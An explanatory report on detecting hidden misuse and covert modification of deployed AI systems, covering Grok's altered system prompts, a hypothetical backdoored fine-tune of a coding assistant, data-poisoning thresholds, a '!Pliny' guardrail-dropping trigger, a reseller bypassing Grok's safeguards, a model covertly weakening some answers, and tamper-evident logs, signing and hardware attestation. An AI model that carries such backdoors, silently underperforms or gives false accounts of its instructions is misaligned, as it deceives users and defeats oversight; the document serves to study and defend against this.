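# Detecting hidden misuse and covert modification of deployed AI systems

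## Hidden misuse of deployed AI and who could notice it

A deployed AI system is a trained model that runs on servers and answers requests from users, who see only its answers. The organisation that runs it is its operator. Someone with the right access can secretly retrain the model, rewrite its instructions, copy it or replace it with another model, and a customer can use it in ways the operator never agreed to. Detecting hidden misuse means establishing that something like this has happened, from the position of a user or someone else who was not involved. The methods come from cryptography, computer security, statistics and ordinary auditing, and they differ considerably in how much the checker must take on trust.

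Two incidents in 2025 illustrate the problem simply. Both involve Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, and its operator xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which is called SpaceXSI in its *Terms of Service* (2026). Like most chatbots, Grok has a system prompt, text that the operator places before every conversation to steer the answers. In February 2025 several X users noticed a new instruction in it to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". They could read it because xAI left the prompt open to users. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder, confirmed the change and blamed it on a former OpenAI employee who had not asked anyone, and xAI removed it. *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (Nolan, 2025) quotes him as adding that "the system is working as it should". He had a point, since outsiders had found the exact words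 and got them removed. But the openness was less secure than he suggested, because the same prompt contained an instruction never to display it, as The Decoder's *xAI alters Grok chatbot to shield Elon Musk from misinformation claims* (2025) pointed out.

At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, someone altered the prompt of the Grok account that replies to posts on X. Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in answers about baseball salaries and the name of a streaming service. Aric Toler of the *New York Times* documented the pattern first, and CNBC reproduced it. Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, sent Grok a photograph from a dog show, asked "is this true?" and got the same material. In Newsday (2025), she reasoned that somebody must have "hard-coded" the answers, because chatbot answers normally vary and these kept making nearly identical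 points. She also concluded that whoever did it had made a mistake, because the response came up far more often than anyone could have intended.

That was a sensible inference, and an outsider could not have gone much further. Golbeck could see that the answers were odd, but she could not establish whether the cause lay in the prompt, the model or some filter between them, or who had put it there. Asking Grok did not help, because it gave conflicting answers. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that CNBC received a reply denying that anyone had programmed the topic in. Other users received replies claiming that Grok was under instructions to treat the genocide as real.

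Nearly two days after the change, xAI said that an employee, whom it did not name, had bypassed its code review to make an "unauthorized modification." The company promised to publish Grok's system prompts on the public code-sharing site GitHub, add checks to prevent employees from editing the prompt without review, and set up a 24-hour team to watch for bad answers.

In July 2025, within two months of xAI's promise to publish Grok's system prompts, Grok posted antisemitic material. A post-mortem from the Grok account blamed several lines in the prompt, including "you are not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Willison reported in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* that this line was not in the history of the published prompts. xAI was updating the public copy by hand, and he urged the company to automate the updates. Readers on GitHub cannot compare a published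 prompt with what is running on the servers, so they have to rely on the operator's statement.

Few operators publish their system prompts. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* credited Anthropic and xAI with publishing prompts and found no such transparency at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba. Anthropic's published prompts cover its own website and apps but not the interface through which other companies build on its models. By April 2026, Willison counted Anthropic as the only major lab that published the prompts for its chat products (*54 posts tagged “system-prompts”*). The EU's Code of Practice asks signatories to include the system prompt in their Model Report, a written account of the model that the code requires.

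### Weights, instructions and uses

A secret change can sit in a model's prompt or in its weights, the learned numbers that determine how it behaves. When xAI released the weights of an early model, Grok-1, Willison noted in *14 posts tagged “grok”* that there were 314 billion of them, in a download of about 318 gigabytes. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model. It changes the weights, or adds a small set of new ones, until the outputs resemble examples supplied by an engineer. A hospital might fine-tune a general model on its discharge letters to get drafts in the house style.

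The same procedure works equally well for covert purposes. Banerjee, a researcher on AI security, describes experiments at Anthropic in which researchers fine-tuned models to behave normally until a trigger appeared in the input, and then write vulnerable code. The behaviour survived standard safety training. Suppose an engineer at a firm that sells a coding assistant does this without permission. She fine-tunes the approved model on a few thousand examples so that it leaves a security hole whenever the code mentions a particular bank, then loads the result onto the servers under the approved model's name. The assistant still passes its usual tests, and customers see the same product at the same speed. This unauthorised fine-tune is a useful test case for every detection method.

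Real cases are less clear. In April 2025 The Decoder found that Grok no longer named Musk and Trump as the biggest spreaders of misinformation on X, however the reporter phrased the question. xAI maintained that the prompt had not changed. In *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025), The Decoder suspected fine-tuning on the server or some adjustment of the probabilities from which the model picks its words. When someone asked for openness about such controls, Babuschkin answered "Good point". Outsiders had no way to confirm either explanation.

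The instructions and software around a model are easier to alter than the model itself, since changing them requires no training. In the May incident, for example, one edit to a text file changed what Grok posted across X within hours. The surrounding software also includes the filters that screen requests and the programs that decide which model answers them.

A system can also serve a hidden purpose without being altered. In August 2025 the *Guardian*, *+972 Magazine* and *Local Call* reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was using Microsoft's Azure cloud to store and process intercepted phone calls of Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank. Human Rights Watch's *Microsoft should avoid contributing to rights abuses* (2025) summarises the investigation. Microsoft opened a review. On principle it did not look at the customer's content, so it reviewed its own financial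 statements, internal documents and messages. It already held these records but examined them for this purpose only after the journalists' report. Microsoft (2025) wrote that they supported parts of the reporting, including the Israeli defence ministry's consumption of storage in the Netherlands and its use of AI services. In September the company disabled some of the subscriptions.

*AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) defines integrity as keeping AI systems "free from secret or unauthorized modifications that could compromise their outputs or behavior". The term comes from information security, where it is used alongside confidentiality (keeping secrets) and availability (keeping the service up). Because the definition covers modifications that are either secret or unauthorized, a change that the chief executive approved but hid from customers is still a breach. The Azure case falls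 outside the definition because nobody modified anything.

Banerjee and Aarne divide attacks on integrity into sabotage and subversion. Sabotage makes a model less capable or more expensive to run. Subversion plants behaviour that advances the attacker's interests. This behaviour ranges from a steady political slant, to backdoors that activate on a trigger, to secret loyalties, in which a model advances one party's interests without disclosing it. Banerjee and Aarne expect performance tests to reveal sabotage and repeated questioning to reveal a steady slant, since the slant appears throughout the model's answers. Backdoors are harder to detect because they can lie dormant during testing.

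The engineer's fine-tune is a backdoor that is hard to detect because its trigger is narrow. Banerjee points out that a trigger as broad as "any American code" would probably be discovered before release, while one that requires an obscure string such as "var_47" may stay hidden but harms only code containing that string. The May change to Grok was clumsy and had no working trigger at all. The public caught it within hours, but that is weak evidence about the chances of catching a careful one.

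### Who could do it, and who could notice

Banerjee and Aarne classify attackers largely by who they are: nation-states, which they think are the most likely, then insiders, terrorist organisations, and AI agents with their own aims. For detection, it is more useful to classify attackers by their access to the system, because access determines what traces the misuse leaves. A foreign intelligence service, for instance, would have to act as a customer, steal the weights, or recruit an employee.

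An outside customer can send requests and, where the operator sells fine-tuning as a service, train a private variant of the model. In August 2026, Todd reported in *Uncensored AI Service Tied to Grok, Despite Its No-Jailbreak Claims* that researchers at ThreatDown, a security company, had traced Kriminal.ai, a chatbot for cybercriminals, to Grok. It was reselling access to Grok with the safeguards bypassed. Outsiders can occasionally affect a model's weights too, through its training data. Banerjee recounts a case that nobody seems to have planned, in which Grok 4, after training on X posts full of safeguard-breaking prompts by a researcher known as Pliny the Liberator, would drop its guardrails when a user typed "!Pliny".

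A thief who copies the weights can run and fine-tune the model on other machines. The operator has no record of what happens there, and the developer can at best recognise the stolen model by its outputs.

An employee has legitimate credentials for the system, as in both Grok incidents. Banerjee and Aarne point to junior engineers, who work with training data and weights every day and attract less notice than executives.

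The operator itself may also misuse the system, which changes the value of almost every check. Banerjee and Aarne observe that executives can often override security controls and influence the reviews that should catch them. A milder case occurred in June 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5. The model gave deliberately weakened answers to some requests about frontier AI development without telling the user. Anthropic disclosed this in a paragraph of a 319-page system card and estimated that it affected 0.03% of traffic. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the company made the restriction visible and apologised after a day of protest. Anthropic had defended the restriction as a way to avoid speeding up the developers most willing to break its terms, so it is debatable whether this was misuse.

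The essay *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* reports that safety researchers could not tell whether their own work would trigger the restriction, and that users could not report mistaken triggers they never saw. One commenter was switched to a weaker model after the restriction had become visible, and wrote that they would not have known without the notice because the work was still good. A general performance test would hardly register a drop confined to three requests in ten thousand, so such tests could miss sabotage that is equally rare.

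Those who might notice also differ by position. The table gives the usual case; a contract or a law can widen any row.

| Possible detector | Can see | Usually cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary user | Their own questions and the answers | The weights, an unpublished prompt, other people's answers |
| Customer or researcher running tests | Answers to thousands of inputs of their choosing | Which file produced the answers, or how the system treats someone else |
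| Journalist | Pooled complaints, leaked documents, inside sources | The servers |
| Auditor or regulator | Whatever the operator or the law opens: weights, logs, staff | Anything the operator leaves out |
| Rival, or developer of a copied model | The suspect model's outputs, plus any secret signal planted in its own model beforehand | The suspect's weights and training data |
| Cloud host | Storage, computing time, billing | Content it has agreed not to read |
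| Operator's security staff | In principle everything | What a superior keeps from them |

The upper rows of the table describe black-box access, which means only sending inputs and reading outputs. A customer with black-box access could send the coding assistant a thousand programming tasks and inspect the code, but would learn nothing about the backdoor unless one of the tasks mentioned the bank. White-box access means being able to read the weights and the model's internal activity. An auditor with white-box access could compare the assistant's weights with those of the approved version. Banerjee and Aarne think that black-box tests are unlikely to uncover backdoors and that white-box methods can often find what those tests miss. Most third parties, meaning anyone who checks a system without operating it, have only black-box access.

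### Preventing, detecting and proving

Preventing a change, detecting it and proving it to others are separate tasks. At xAI in May 2025, prevention failed because an employee got around the review. The public noticed the change, but what had changed was never proven to others, since the evidence for it was xAI's own statement.

For the coding assistant, prevention might be a rule that two people must approve any weights before deployment, as Banerjee and Aarne recommend. Detection might be an alarm that sounds when the running model differs from the approved one. Proof is evidence that would convince the bank or a court, neither of which has reason to take the firm's word. An internal alarm is useful for detection but is weak proof, because whoever controls it could have silenced it.

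The basic tool for such an alarm is a hash, a short value that a fixed procedure computes from a file. Under SHA-256, a common standard, the word "hello" gives a string of 64 characters beginning 2cf24dba, and "Hello" gives one beginning 185f8db3. Hundreds of gigabytes of model weights also give a 64-character hash, and changing a single weight will, in practice, change it. Banerjee and Aarne want operators to regularly compare the deployed model's hash with a reference hash, ideally through a hardware-enforced channel.

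That comparison would expose the engineer's fine-tune, provided somebody runs it and it covers everything the server loads. If she left the main file alone and added a small set of new weights beside it, the main file's hash would stay the same. Banerjee suspects that developers in a hurry skip checks they already have the data to run.

To create a digital signature, the signer uses a private key to produce a value from a file's hash. Anyone with the matching public key can then confirm that the holder of the private key signed that exact file. If the firm's release manager signs the approved weights, the engineer's version won't have a valid signature unless the manager is in on the scheme and signs it too.

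A commitment is a published value that binds its author to certain data without revealing the data. One common recipe takes the data *m*, adds a long random string *r*, and publishes the hash of the two together:

*c* = H(*m* ‖ *r*)

An operator could publish *c* for its system prompt on the day the prompt goes into service. If a dispute arises later, the operator gives *m* and *r* to an auditor, who recomputes the hash and checks whether it matches *c*. The operator cannot substitute a different prompt afterwards, because the hash would not match. The random string prevents outsiders from guessing a short prompt and testing the guess against *c*. If xAI had done this for every prompt, an auditor could have checked in July 2025 whether the blamed line belonged to a version that the company had committed to. The check would not have shown whether Grok's servers had used that version. Transparency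 logs, which are public records that can only be added to, apply the same method to a long series of commitments.

Many other methods return a probability or a score instead of a match, and two numbers describe how good they are. The detection rate is the share of real cases that a test flags, and the false positive rate is the share of innocent cases that it wrongly flags. A test that flags 90 of 100 tampered models and 5 of 100 untouched ones has a detection rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 5%. How far to believe a flag depends on a further number, the proportion of models that really are tampered with. Write *d* for the detection rate, *f* for the false positive rate and *p* for that proportion; the share of flags that are correct is then

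*dp* / (*dp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

If one model in a hundred has been tampered with, the probability that a model flagged by the test above is one of them is 0.009 / (0.009 + 0.0495), or about 15%. Roughly five of every six accusations would be against an innocent operator.

A high detection rate can also be inadequate when the attacker can try many times. Banerjee and Aarne consider a filter that removes 99.9% of poisoned text from training data. Anthropic researchers had found that 250 malicious documents, about 287,000 tokens (word fragments), were enough to plant a backdoor. To get that much past the filter, an attacker would have to publish about 287 million tokens, or 0.00029% of the 100 trillion a very large model might train on.

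## Logs that reveal later changes to the record

A commitment fixes one file at one moment, but an operator may change a system's prompts, weights and access rights every week. An investigator wants to know what changed, in what order, who approved it, and whether anyone has altered the record since. Ordinary server logs are weak evidence on the last point, because an administrator who makes an improper change can often edit the log as well. Cryptographic methods that the web has relied on for more than ten years can reveal such edits with little computation, but they help much less when an event was never logged.

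### Chains and trees

In a hash chain, every entry contains the hash of the entry before it. Suppose entry 3 in the log of the firm that sells the coding assistant records the engineer's fine-tuning job. If she rewrites entry 3, its hash no longer matches the value in entry 4. She can update entry 4, but that changes entry 4's hash, so she also has to update entry 5 and every entry after it. A computer can do this quickly. But the change can still be detected if someone has a copy of a later hash that she cannot reach. For example, if an auditor noted the hash of entry 500 last week, the rewritten entry 500 will have a different hash.

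The last entry is vulnerable because no later entry contains its hash. For *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) built a log for AI agents (programs in which a model uses software tools to take actions). They then tampered with a log of 10,000 events at ten positions. The hash chain alone exposed every edit except the one to the final entry.

A chain is also slow to check. To confirm that entry 3 belongs to a chain of a million entries, a reader has to work through all the entries after it. A Merkle tree, named after the cryptographer Ralph Merkle, avoids this by hashing in pairs. With eight entries it looks like this:

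```
                    root
          h1234               h5678
      h12       h34       h56       h78
    h1   h2   h3   h4   h5   h6   h7   h8
```

The bottom row holds the hashes of the eight entries. The value h12 is the hash of h1 and h2 joined together, h1234 is the hash of h12 and h34, and the root is the hash of h1234 and h5678. A change to any entry changes the root. The standard construction puts a zero byte in front of each entry and a one byte in front of each pair of hashes before hashing, so that no one can pass off a pair of hashes as an entry. *Right to History* (Zhang, 2026) uses this construction for another agent recorder.

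Suppose a customer knows the root and wants evidence that entry 3 is in the log. The log's keeper sends the entry and an inclusion proof, which consists of the three hashes h4, h12 and h5678. The customer hashes the entry to get h3, combines h3 with h4 to get h34, combines h12 with h34 to get h1234, and combines h1234 with h5678 to compute the root. If the result matches the known root, the entry is in the log. The customer doesn't need to see the other seven entries.

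Doubling the log adds one hash to the proof. A proof for a million entries needs about 20 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 640 bytes. Zhang measured 448 bytes for a log of 10,000 entries. Producing that proof took 19 milliseconds because the prototype first loads every hash in the log, which also made a test with 100,000 entries impractical. Zhang notes that better programming would fix this.

A consistency proof lets a returning reader check that the keeper has only added entries to the log. Suppose the log had six entries on the first visit, so that its root was the hash of h1234 and h56, and now has eight. The keeper supplies h1234, h56 and h78. The reader hashes the first two together to recompute the old root. To compute the new root, the reader hashes h56 with h78, then hashes h1234 with the result. If the results match the old and new roots, the first six entries have not changed, because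 both roots were computed from the same h1234 and h56. As the log gets longer, this proof grows as slowly as the inclusion proof.

Finally, the keeper signs the root together with the number of entries, and usually the time, to produce a signed tree head. If the keeper ever signs two tree heads that no consistency proof can reconcile, anyone who holds both can prove that the keeper did so.

### Break-ins and split views

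An intruder who takes full control of the logging machine can write whatever they like from then on, so the realistic aim is to protect entries written before the break-in. Cryptographers call this protection forward integrity. Bindschaedler and colleagues take this boundary between earlier and later entries from a 1999 paper by Bruce Schneier and John Kelsey. One way to achieve forward integrity is to authenticate each entry with a secret key, then replace the key with its own hash and erase the old one. An intruder then finds only the current key and cannot work out earlier keys from it.

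Another way is to keep sending the latest root somewhere the intruder cannot reach. Bindschaedler and colleagues publish one root for every 100 events on a public blockchain. At one event per second, an intruder could rewrite at most about the last 100 seconds without contradicting a published root. At the prices they assumed, publishing the roots for 100,000 events costs $2.30 on a secondary network and $6,885 on Ethereum's main network. Smaller batches shorten the period an intruder could rewrite, but they cost more.

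The keeper of the log may also be dishonest. It can maintain two logs, one that includes an embarrassing prompt edit and one that leaves it out, and show the second to the auditor. Both logs have valid trees and signatures and pass every inclusion and consistency check. Somebody can detect this deception, called a split view, only by comparing the two tree heads.

Witnesses make that comparison routine. A witness is an independent party that stores the last tree head it saw from a log and requires a consistency proof before countersigning the next, so an honest witness will sign only one of the two histories. If all readers require countersignatures from a majority of the same group of witnesses, any two majorities share at least one member, so the keeper can get both histories accepted only if at least one witness is willing to sign both. Witnesses do not need to see or understand the entries.

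The blockchain serves a similar purpose for parties that have not agreed on whom to trust. When Bindschaedler and colleagues forked their log at ten points, checking each log on its own detected none of the forks, while comparing the logs with the published roots detected all ten. They think organisations that have already agreed on an auditor may do better with an ordinary transparency log, which is cheaper and simpler. Someone still has to monitor the publication of roots, because an operator could delay one while deciding what to put in the entries.

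### How the web does it

When a browser connects to a bank, it relies on a certificate, a signed statement from a certificate authority that a particular public key belongs to the bank's domain. In 2011 an intruder at DigiNotar, a Dutch authority, issued false certificates for Google and other sites, which made it possible to impersonate them. *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem* (Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues, 2025) traces Certificate Transparency to this attack. In that system, certificates go into public logs that nobody can edit without detection, and domain owners check the logs for certificates they never requested. A false certificate can still be logged, but the domain owner can find it and hold the authority to account, because the certificate carries the authority's signature.

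Browsers enforce logging. Chrome and Safari have rejected newly issued certificates without evidence of logging since 2018, and Firefox on desktop computers has done so since 2025. The evidence is a set of signed promises from recognised logs to include the certificate, normally within a day. An attacker therefore has to submit a false certificate to the logs to avoid an error page in the victim's browser, and the domain owner can then use the log entry as proof.

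The logs are useful only if the right people read them. transparency.dev's *Transparency Logs* lists four checks: that an entry is in the log, that the log has only grown, that everyone sees the same log, and that the entries do not show wrongdoing. The first three catch a dishonest log keeper. The fourth is easy to forget, but it matters because, as the article warns, "Lies can also be recorded in logs." The article compares an unread log to shop cameras that nobody watches, which help explain a theft but do not stop it.

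The entry determines who can do the fourth check. Only the domain owner can tell that a certificate is false, but anyone can check the log of software packages for the programming language Go, where one version must never have two different hashes. In either case the checker has to download every entry, because a log cannot provide proof that its search page returned everything relevant.

Anyone can read a published prompt and object to it, but a hash of a model's weights means nothing to a customer. An AI log that records hashes would therefore need readers who know which versions the firm approved, because only they would notice an unapproved one.

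### What an entry should hold

Four kinds of event matter most in cases like the coding assistant and Grok. No standard specifies what a log must record about each one, but the kinds of tampering described so far suggest a minimum.

| Event | What the entry should hold |
|---|---|
| Model loaded | Hashes of every file the server loads, including settings and any small set of added weights; the machine; the time; the approval it relies on |
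| Prompt edited | A commitment to the full new text; the hash of the previous version; the editor; a reviewer's signature; when it goes live |
| Fine-tuning job run | Hashes of the starting weights, the training data, the code and the resulting weights; who asked for the job and who approved it |
| Privileged access used | The person and the account; the reason given; what they read, copied or changed; who authorised it; start and end times |

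The entries are most useful in combination. Every hash in a "model loaded" entry should match the approved result of a training job logged earlier. The hash of the engineer's backdoored version would have no match. If she logged her training job to create one, an investigator would find the hash of her training data and a request under her name.

Bindschaedler and colleagues want the approval field in their log format to carry a cryptographic signature tied to the specific action, because a plain name in a text field is easy to fake. Under that rule, the entry for the May 2025 change to Grok's prompt would have had an editor but no reviewer. The format has seven other fields: the action the model proposed, the rules that checked it, what actually ran, what changed, the sources and environment involved, the versions of the code, and any other agent that delegated the task. They leave out the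 model's written reasoning, partly for privacy and partly because some providers may forbid customers to record it.

Some models go on learning while in service, and for these a single "fine-tuning job" entry is not enough. Nagaraj (2026), in *Telemetry and Concealment in Self-Adapting Generative AI*, proposes a chain with one link per update:

*h*ₜ = Hash(*W*ₜ ‖ *h*ₜ₋₁ ‖ Hash(*B*ₜ))

Here *W*ₜ is the weights after update *t*, *B*ₜ is the batch of data used for that update, and *h*ₜ₋₁ is the previous link. Changing any earlier version of the weights changes every later link, so a validator who already has the latest link can detect the change. But rechecking the chain as written requires every past version of the weights, and Nagaraj accepts that storing them all is infeasible for a large model. Hashing the weights separately and chaining those short hashes would avoid this problem.

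Nagaraj also suggests saving effort by logging a change only when the model's answers to a fixed set of inputs have drifted past a threshold. This would be a serious mistake in the case of the engineer's fine-tune, because her narrow trigger would probably keep the drift below the threshold, so the change would not be logged. A log meant to catch backdoors should record every change to the weights, even if it looks harmless.

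### Signing model files

Part of this system already exists for downloadable models. Sigstore is a free software-signing service set up after the SolarWinds attack of 2020, and Meiklejohn and colleagues adapted it to AI models. A publisher logs in with an ordinary account, such as one from Google or Microsoft. Sigstore issues a certificate that links the account to a new key and typically expires after ten minutes. The publisher's software signs the model's hash with that key and submits the signature to a public log called Rekor, which returns an inclusion proof. Users download the proof and signature with the model and check them offline.

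The short-lived key matters because people are bad at looking after permanent ones. Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, had already let publishers sign models with keys they managed themselves, but fewer than 2% of its models were signed this way.

Signing a model takes little time beyond that needed to read and hash its files. On a server with 128 virtual processors, Meiklejohn and colleagues signed a 14-gigabyte Gemma model in 1.4 seconds. Llama 3.1 405B, at 2,276 gigabytes, took 32 minutes, and all but about half a second of that was spent hashing. A user who verifies the signature has to hash the files again, but the rest of the check takes about 6 milliseconds.

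Signing models and logging the signatures publicly protects users against altered copies published under a trusted name. Researchers found 1,681 leaked access tokens for Hugging Face accounts, and a thief with such a token could upload a changed model under the owner's name. Meiklejohn and colleagues suggest that the site could sign every upload automatically. The thief's upload would then create a public log entry that the owner could find. Users cannot tell from a valid signature how the model behaves or what data went into it.

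Signing is less useful to customers of a hosted service, since they never receive the file and cannot match the signature to what the servers run. It is more useful inside the firm, provided the servers cannot load anything unsigned.

### Recorders for agents

A log that records what a model does, as well as which model it is, has far more entries, so speed matters more. The recorder that Bindschaedler and colleagues built uses 512 bytes and about 48 microseconds for a typical event, compared with 272 bytes and 20 microseconds for a plain text log. About one event in a hundred takes some 30 milliseconds, because it closes a batch and triggers the signing of a new root. Both delays are short compared with the time an agent spends waiting for a website or a database.

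In single runs on simulated logs, with no intruder trying to outwit it, the full system detected every edit, deletion, reordering and fork, with no false alarms. This shows that the program computes and compares hashes correctly, but the result is not comparable to the detection rate of a statistical test.

The more surprising benefit was easier searching. The researchers planted an attack in a simulated log and searched for the entry showing when a safety rule had evaluated the destructive command. A keyword search of the plain log returned 79 lines, only one of them relevant, whereas a query on the structured fields returned just the relevant one. They concede that a mature audit system would have been a stronger baseline than plain text. Still, someone investigating a covert change has to find the relevant entry before its integrity is useful.

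Zhang's recorder is for people who run agents on their own computers, where no company keeps a log. Every action has to pass through a small trusted program that checks permission, writes the entry and returns a receipt. The program takes roughly 0.7 to 1.3 milliseconds per action and handles about 400 actions a second, which is enough for one person. To test the recorder, Zhang bypassed the program and edited the third of five entries directly in the database. The inclusion proof for that entry then failed.

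That result holds against a misbehaving agent, but Zhang acknowledges that someone with administrator rights over the computer could stop the recorder, rewrite the database and build a new tree over the false entries. Only a tree head saved elsewhere beforehand would expose this. The software can export tree heads but does not yet publish them.

### Events that never reach the log

The methods described so far protect only what was recorded. Bindschaedler and colleagues state that they do not aim for completeness. An action that bypasses the recorder leaves no entry, and nobody can tell from the log alone that an event went missing before its batch closed. The coding-assistant engineer could therefore start her model from a script that skips the logger.

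She could also log the approved model's hash while loading her own file. Recorders generally accept what they receive. In Zhang's system, for example, an agent runs a command itself and then reports the result to the recorder, which checks the report's format but not its accuracy.

Recording each action before taking it is a partial remedy. Many systems answer a request at once and write the log in the background, so a crash between the two steps loses the evidence. Beshane (2026), in *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System*, measured how much closing this gap slows a system. The test system checks each request against a written policy and gives the caller a signed receipt for its decision to allow or refuse it. When it signed the receipt without waiting for the disk, the median delay was 0.14 milliseconds and it handled about 27,000 requests a second. Waiting until the record was on disk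 raised the median delay to 16 milliseconds and cut the rate to about 240 requests a second. Adding workers did not help, because entries must be written one at a time to keep their order.

A user waiting several seconds for a chatbot would not notice a 16-millisecond delay, but a limit of 240 requests a second would constrain a busy service. The limit is not a problem for the events in the table above, because a firm loads models, edits prompts and starts training jobs rarely enough to wait for the disk write every time.

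The receipt also helps, because a caller who keeps it can later demand the matching entry, and an operator that has deleted the entry cannot produce it. Beshane notes that the receipts cover only requests that pass through the guarded point, and that the holder of the signing key can still show different histories to different people. A secret fine-tune has no outside caller, so nobody would hold a receipt.

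A stronger remedy is to refuse anything unlogged, as browsers do with certificates. For the coding assistant, the server would load weights only if they came with an inclusion proof and a valid approval. Zhang's recorder applies a similar rule to agents, rejecting any action on a target that nobody has listed for them. In one test it recorded all 15 permitted actions and rejected five forbidden ones. By default it did not log the rejected actions, an odd choice for a security tool, since failed attempts are often the first sign of an intruder. Zhang presents this as a trade-off and says users could turn such entries on.

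Google's browser rejects certificates that have not been logged, and the certificate authorities that issue them have no control over the browser. In a hosted AI service, however, the server that would refuse the engineer's model belongs to her employer, and anyone able to replace the program that loads models can remove the check. Apple avoids this problem in its cloud AI by having the customer's device do the checking. The device sends requests only to servers that can show they run a publicly logged software image. An operator that deliberately omits entries is harder to deal with than a rogue employee, because it may control both the log and the check.

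Records kept by outside parties can expose some gaps in a firm's logs. A fine-tuning job uses chips for hours, and if the firm rents them, the cloud host has a bill for that time. Microsoft's review of the Azure case relied on records of this kind. If a bill shows eight hours of training with no matching log entry, an auditor can ask the firm to explain those hours, though the mismatch alone does not prove misuse.

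### The privacy cost

A complete record of what an AI system did contains a great deal about its users. Bindschaedler and colleagues therefore keep the contents of events out of the tree, which covers only hashes and basic facts such as the time and the name of the tool. The contents are encrypted and stored elsewhere, with a separate key for each event. An auditor investigating three events out of a thousand gets three keys and cannot read the contents of the other events.

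This works as long as the audit is cooperative. All the keys for a batch derive from one batch key, so a court that obtains that key can read every event in the batch. The basic facts also remain readable and may be revealing on their own. A bare hash would not hide short contents, such as a yes-or-no answer, so these also need the random string of a proper commitment.

A log that nobody can alter conflicts with a person's right to have their data erased. The usual compromise is to destroy the encryption keys, which leaves the tree intact but makes the contents unreadable. Bindschaedler and colleagues do not claim that this satisfies EU data protection law. They say that depends on the jurisdiction and on what the remaining facts reveal. If the operator accidentally loses the contents, an investigator can still prove that an event existed but cannot read it.

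### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act requires logs for systems it classes as high-risk. These include systems for uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and safety components of products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices. According to the European Commission's *Article 12* page, high-risk systems must be technically able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, including events relevant to identifying risks and substantial modifications. Under Article 19, as reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, providers must keep the logs for at least six months. Article 26(6) sets the same minimum for organisations that use the systems, according to the aai-institute.

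These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published that July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems. The amendment did not change the wording of Articles 12, 19 and 26, but it allows the Commission to limit some requirements, including those on logging, for Annex I products whose own safety laws already give equivalent protection.

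Systems on the market before the relevant date are exempt until their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A covert fine-tune might well count as a significant change, but an exempt system may have no compulsory log to reveal it.

The Act is also vague about how good the logs must be. Bindschaedler and colleagues point out that Article 12 does not require cryptographic protection, which leaves room for logs that an administrator can edit. Technical standards could require it, but they are late. The October 2026 update of the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline lists one published standard, on quality management, and says the rest are still in development. Coding assistants and general chatbots would normally fall outside the high-risk category, so these articles would not have required a log of the engineer's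 fine-tune or of the edit to Grok's prompt.

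## Hardware reports on which model is running

Customers of a hosted service never receive the model file, so they cannot use a signed and logged hash to verify what the servers are running. The firm that sells the coding assistant could publish the hash of its approved weights and still answer requests with the engineer's backdoored version.

Signing every answer does not prove which model produced it. *AEX* (2026) describes how to sign the link between a customer's request and the model's reply, which exposes middlemen who alter either one. But the method is explicitly not meant to prove which weights produced the reply or that there was no hidden prompt. A dishonest signer could therefore use different weights or add a hidden prompt and still produce a valid signature.

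In remote attestation, a chip hashes the software that the server starts and signs the hash with a key that the operator is not supposed to be able to extract. The customer's software then compares the hash with a published value. This takes far less computation than recomputing the answers, but the customer has to trust the chip's maker.

### From start-up to the customer's check

Attestation relies on a chip feature called a trusted execution environment, which isolates a program from the machine's owner. The processor encrypts the program's memory and stops other software, including the owner's operating system, from reading or changing it. Current Intel and AMD server chips can protect a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer running inside a real one. Recent NVIDIA chips extend this protection to GPUs, the processors that run large models.

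The process begins when the virtual machine starts. The processor hashes the initial contents of the protected memory, including the firmware that runs first, and the result is the machine's measurement. A customer's software then sends the server a nonce, a random number that it uses only once. In the notation of Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, the chip replies with

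*σ* = Sign*ₛₖ*(Hash(*code*), *nonce*)

where *sk* is a secret key held in the hardware. Because the nonce is new each time, the operator cannot replay an attestation that it saved last month, when the server was still running the approved software.

*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) describes three checks that the customer's software makes. The software confirms that the signature is valid, that the measurement matches a reference value it trusts, and that the nonce is the one it just sent. To check the signature, it follows a chain of certificates, much as a browser does for a bank's website. The chip maker's root certificate authenticates an intermediate key, which authenticates the key in the chip itself. The maker can also revoke certificates, for example after someone finds a flaw in the firmware.

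These checks show that a machine somewhere is running the right software, but not that it is the machine answering the customer. An operator could pass the nonce to that machine and send the customer's questions to a different one. To prevent this, the protected program creates a new pair of keys at start-up and puts the public key in the data that the chip signs. The customer encrypts each question with that public key, so only the attested program can read it.

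If the software is open source and always compiles to exactly the same file, anyone can build it and compute the reference value, which is the expected measurement. If the software is proprietary, the developer supplies the value. Imamura (2026) points out in *Attestable Audit* that the customer then learns only that "something with this digest" (a hash) is running, and has to take the developer's word for what it is.

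### Including the weights and the prompt

The start-up measurement covers the software in memory when the virtual machine launches. If a server loads the model's weights later from a separate file, it could produce a valid attestation while serving the engineer's backdoored model, because the program that runs the model is the approved one and only the weights have changed.

Imamura describes a remedy that works even when the weights are secret. The program that loads the model is open source, so anyone can read it and compute its measurement. It hashes the weights as it loads them and adds the hash to the signed evidence. The customer can trust the hash because the chip attests to the program that computed it. Duddu and He hash the weights once, at startup, so that individual requests are not delayed. This matters a great deal for very large models, because Meiklejohn and colleagues needed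 half an hour to hash the largest Llama model.

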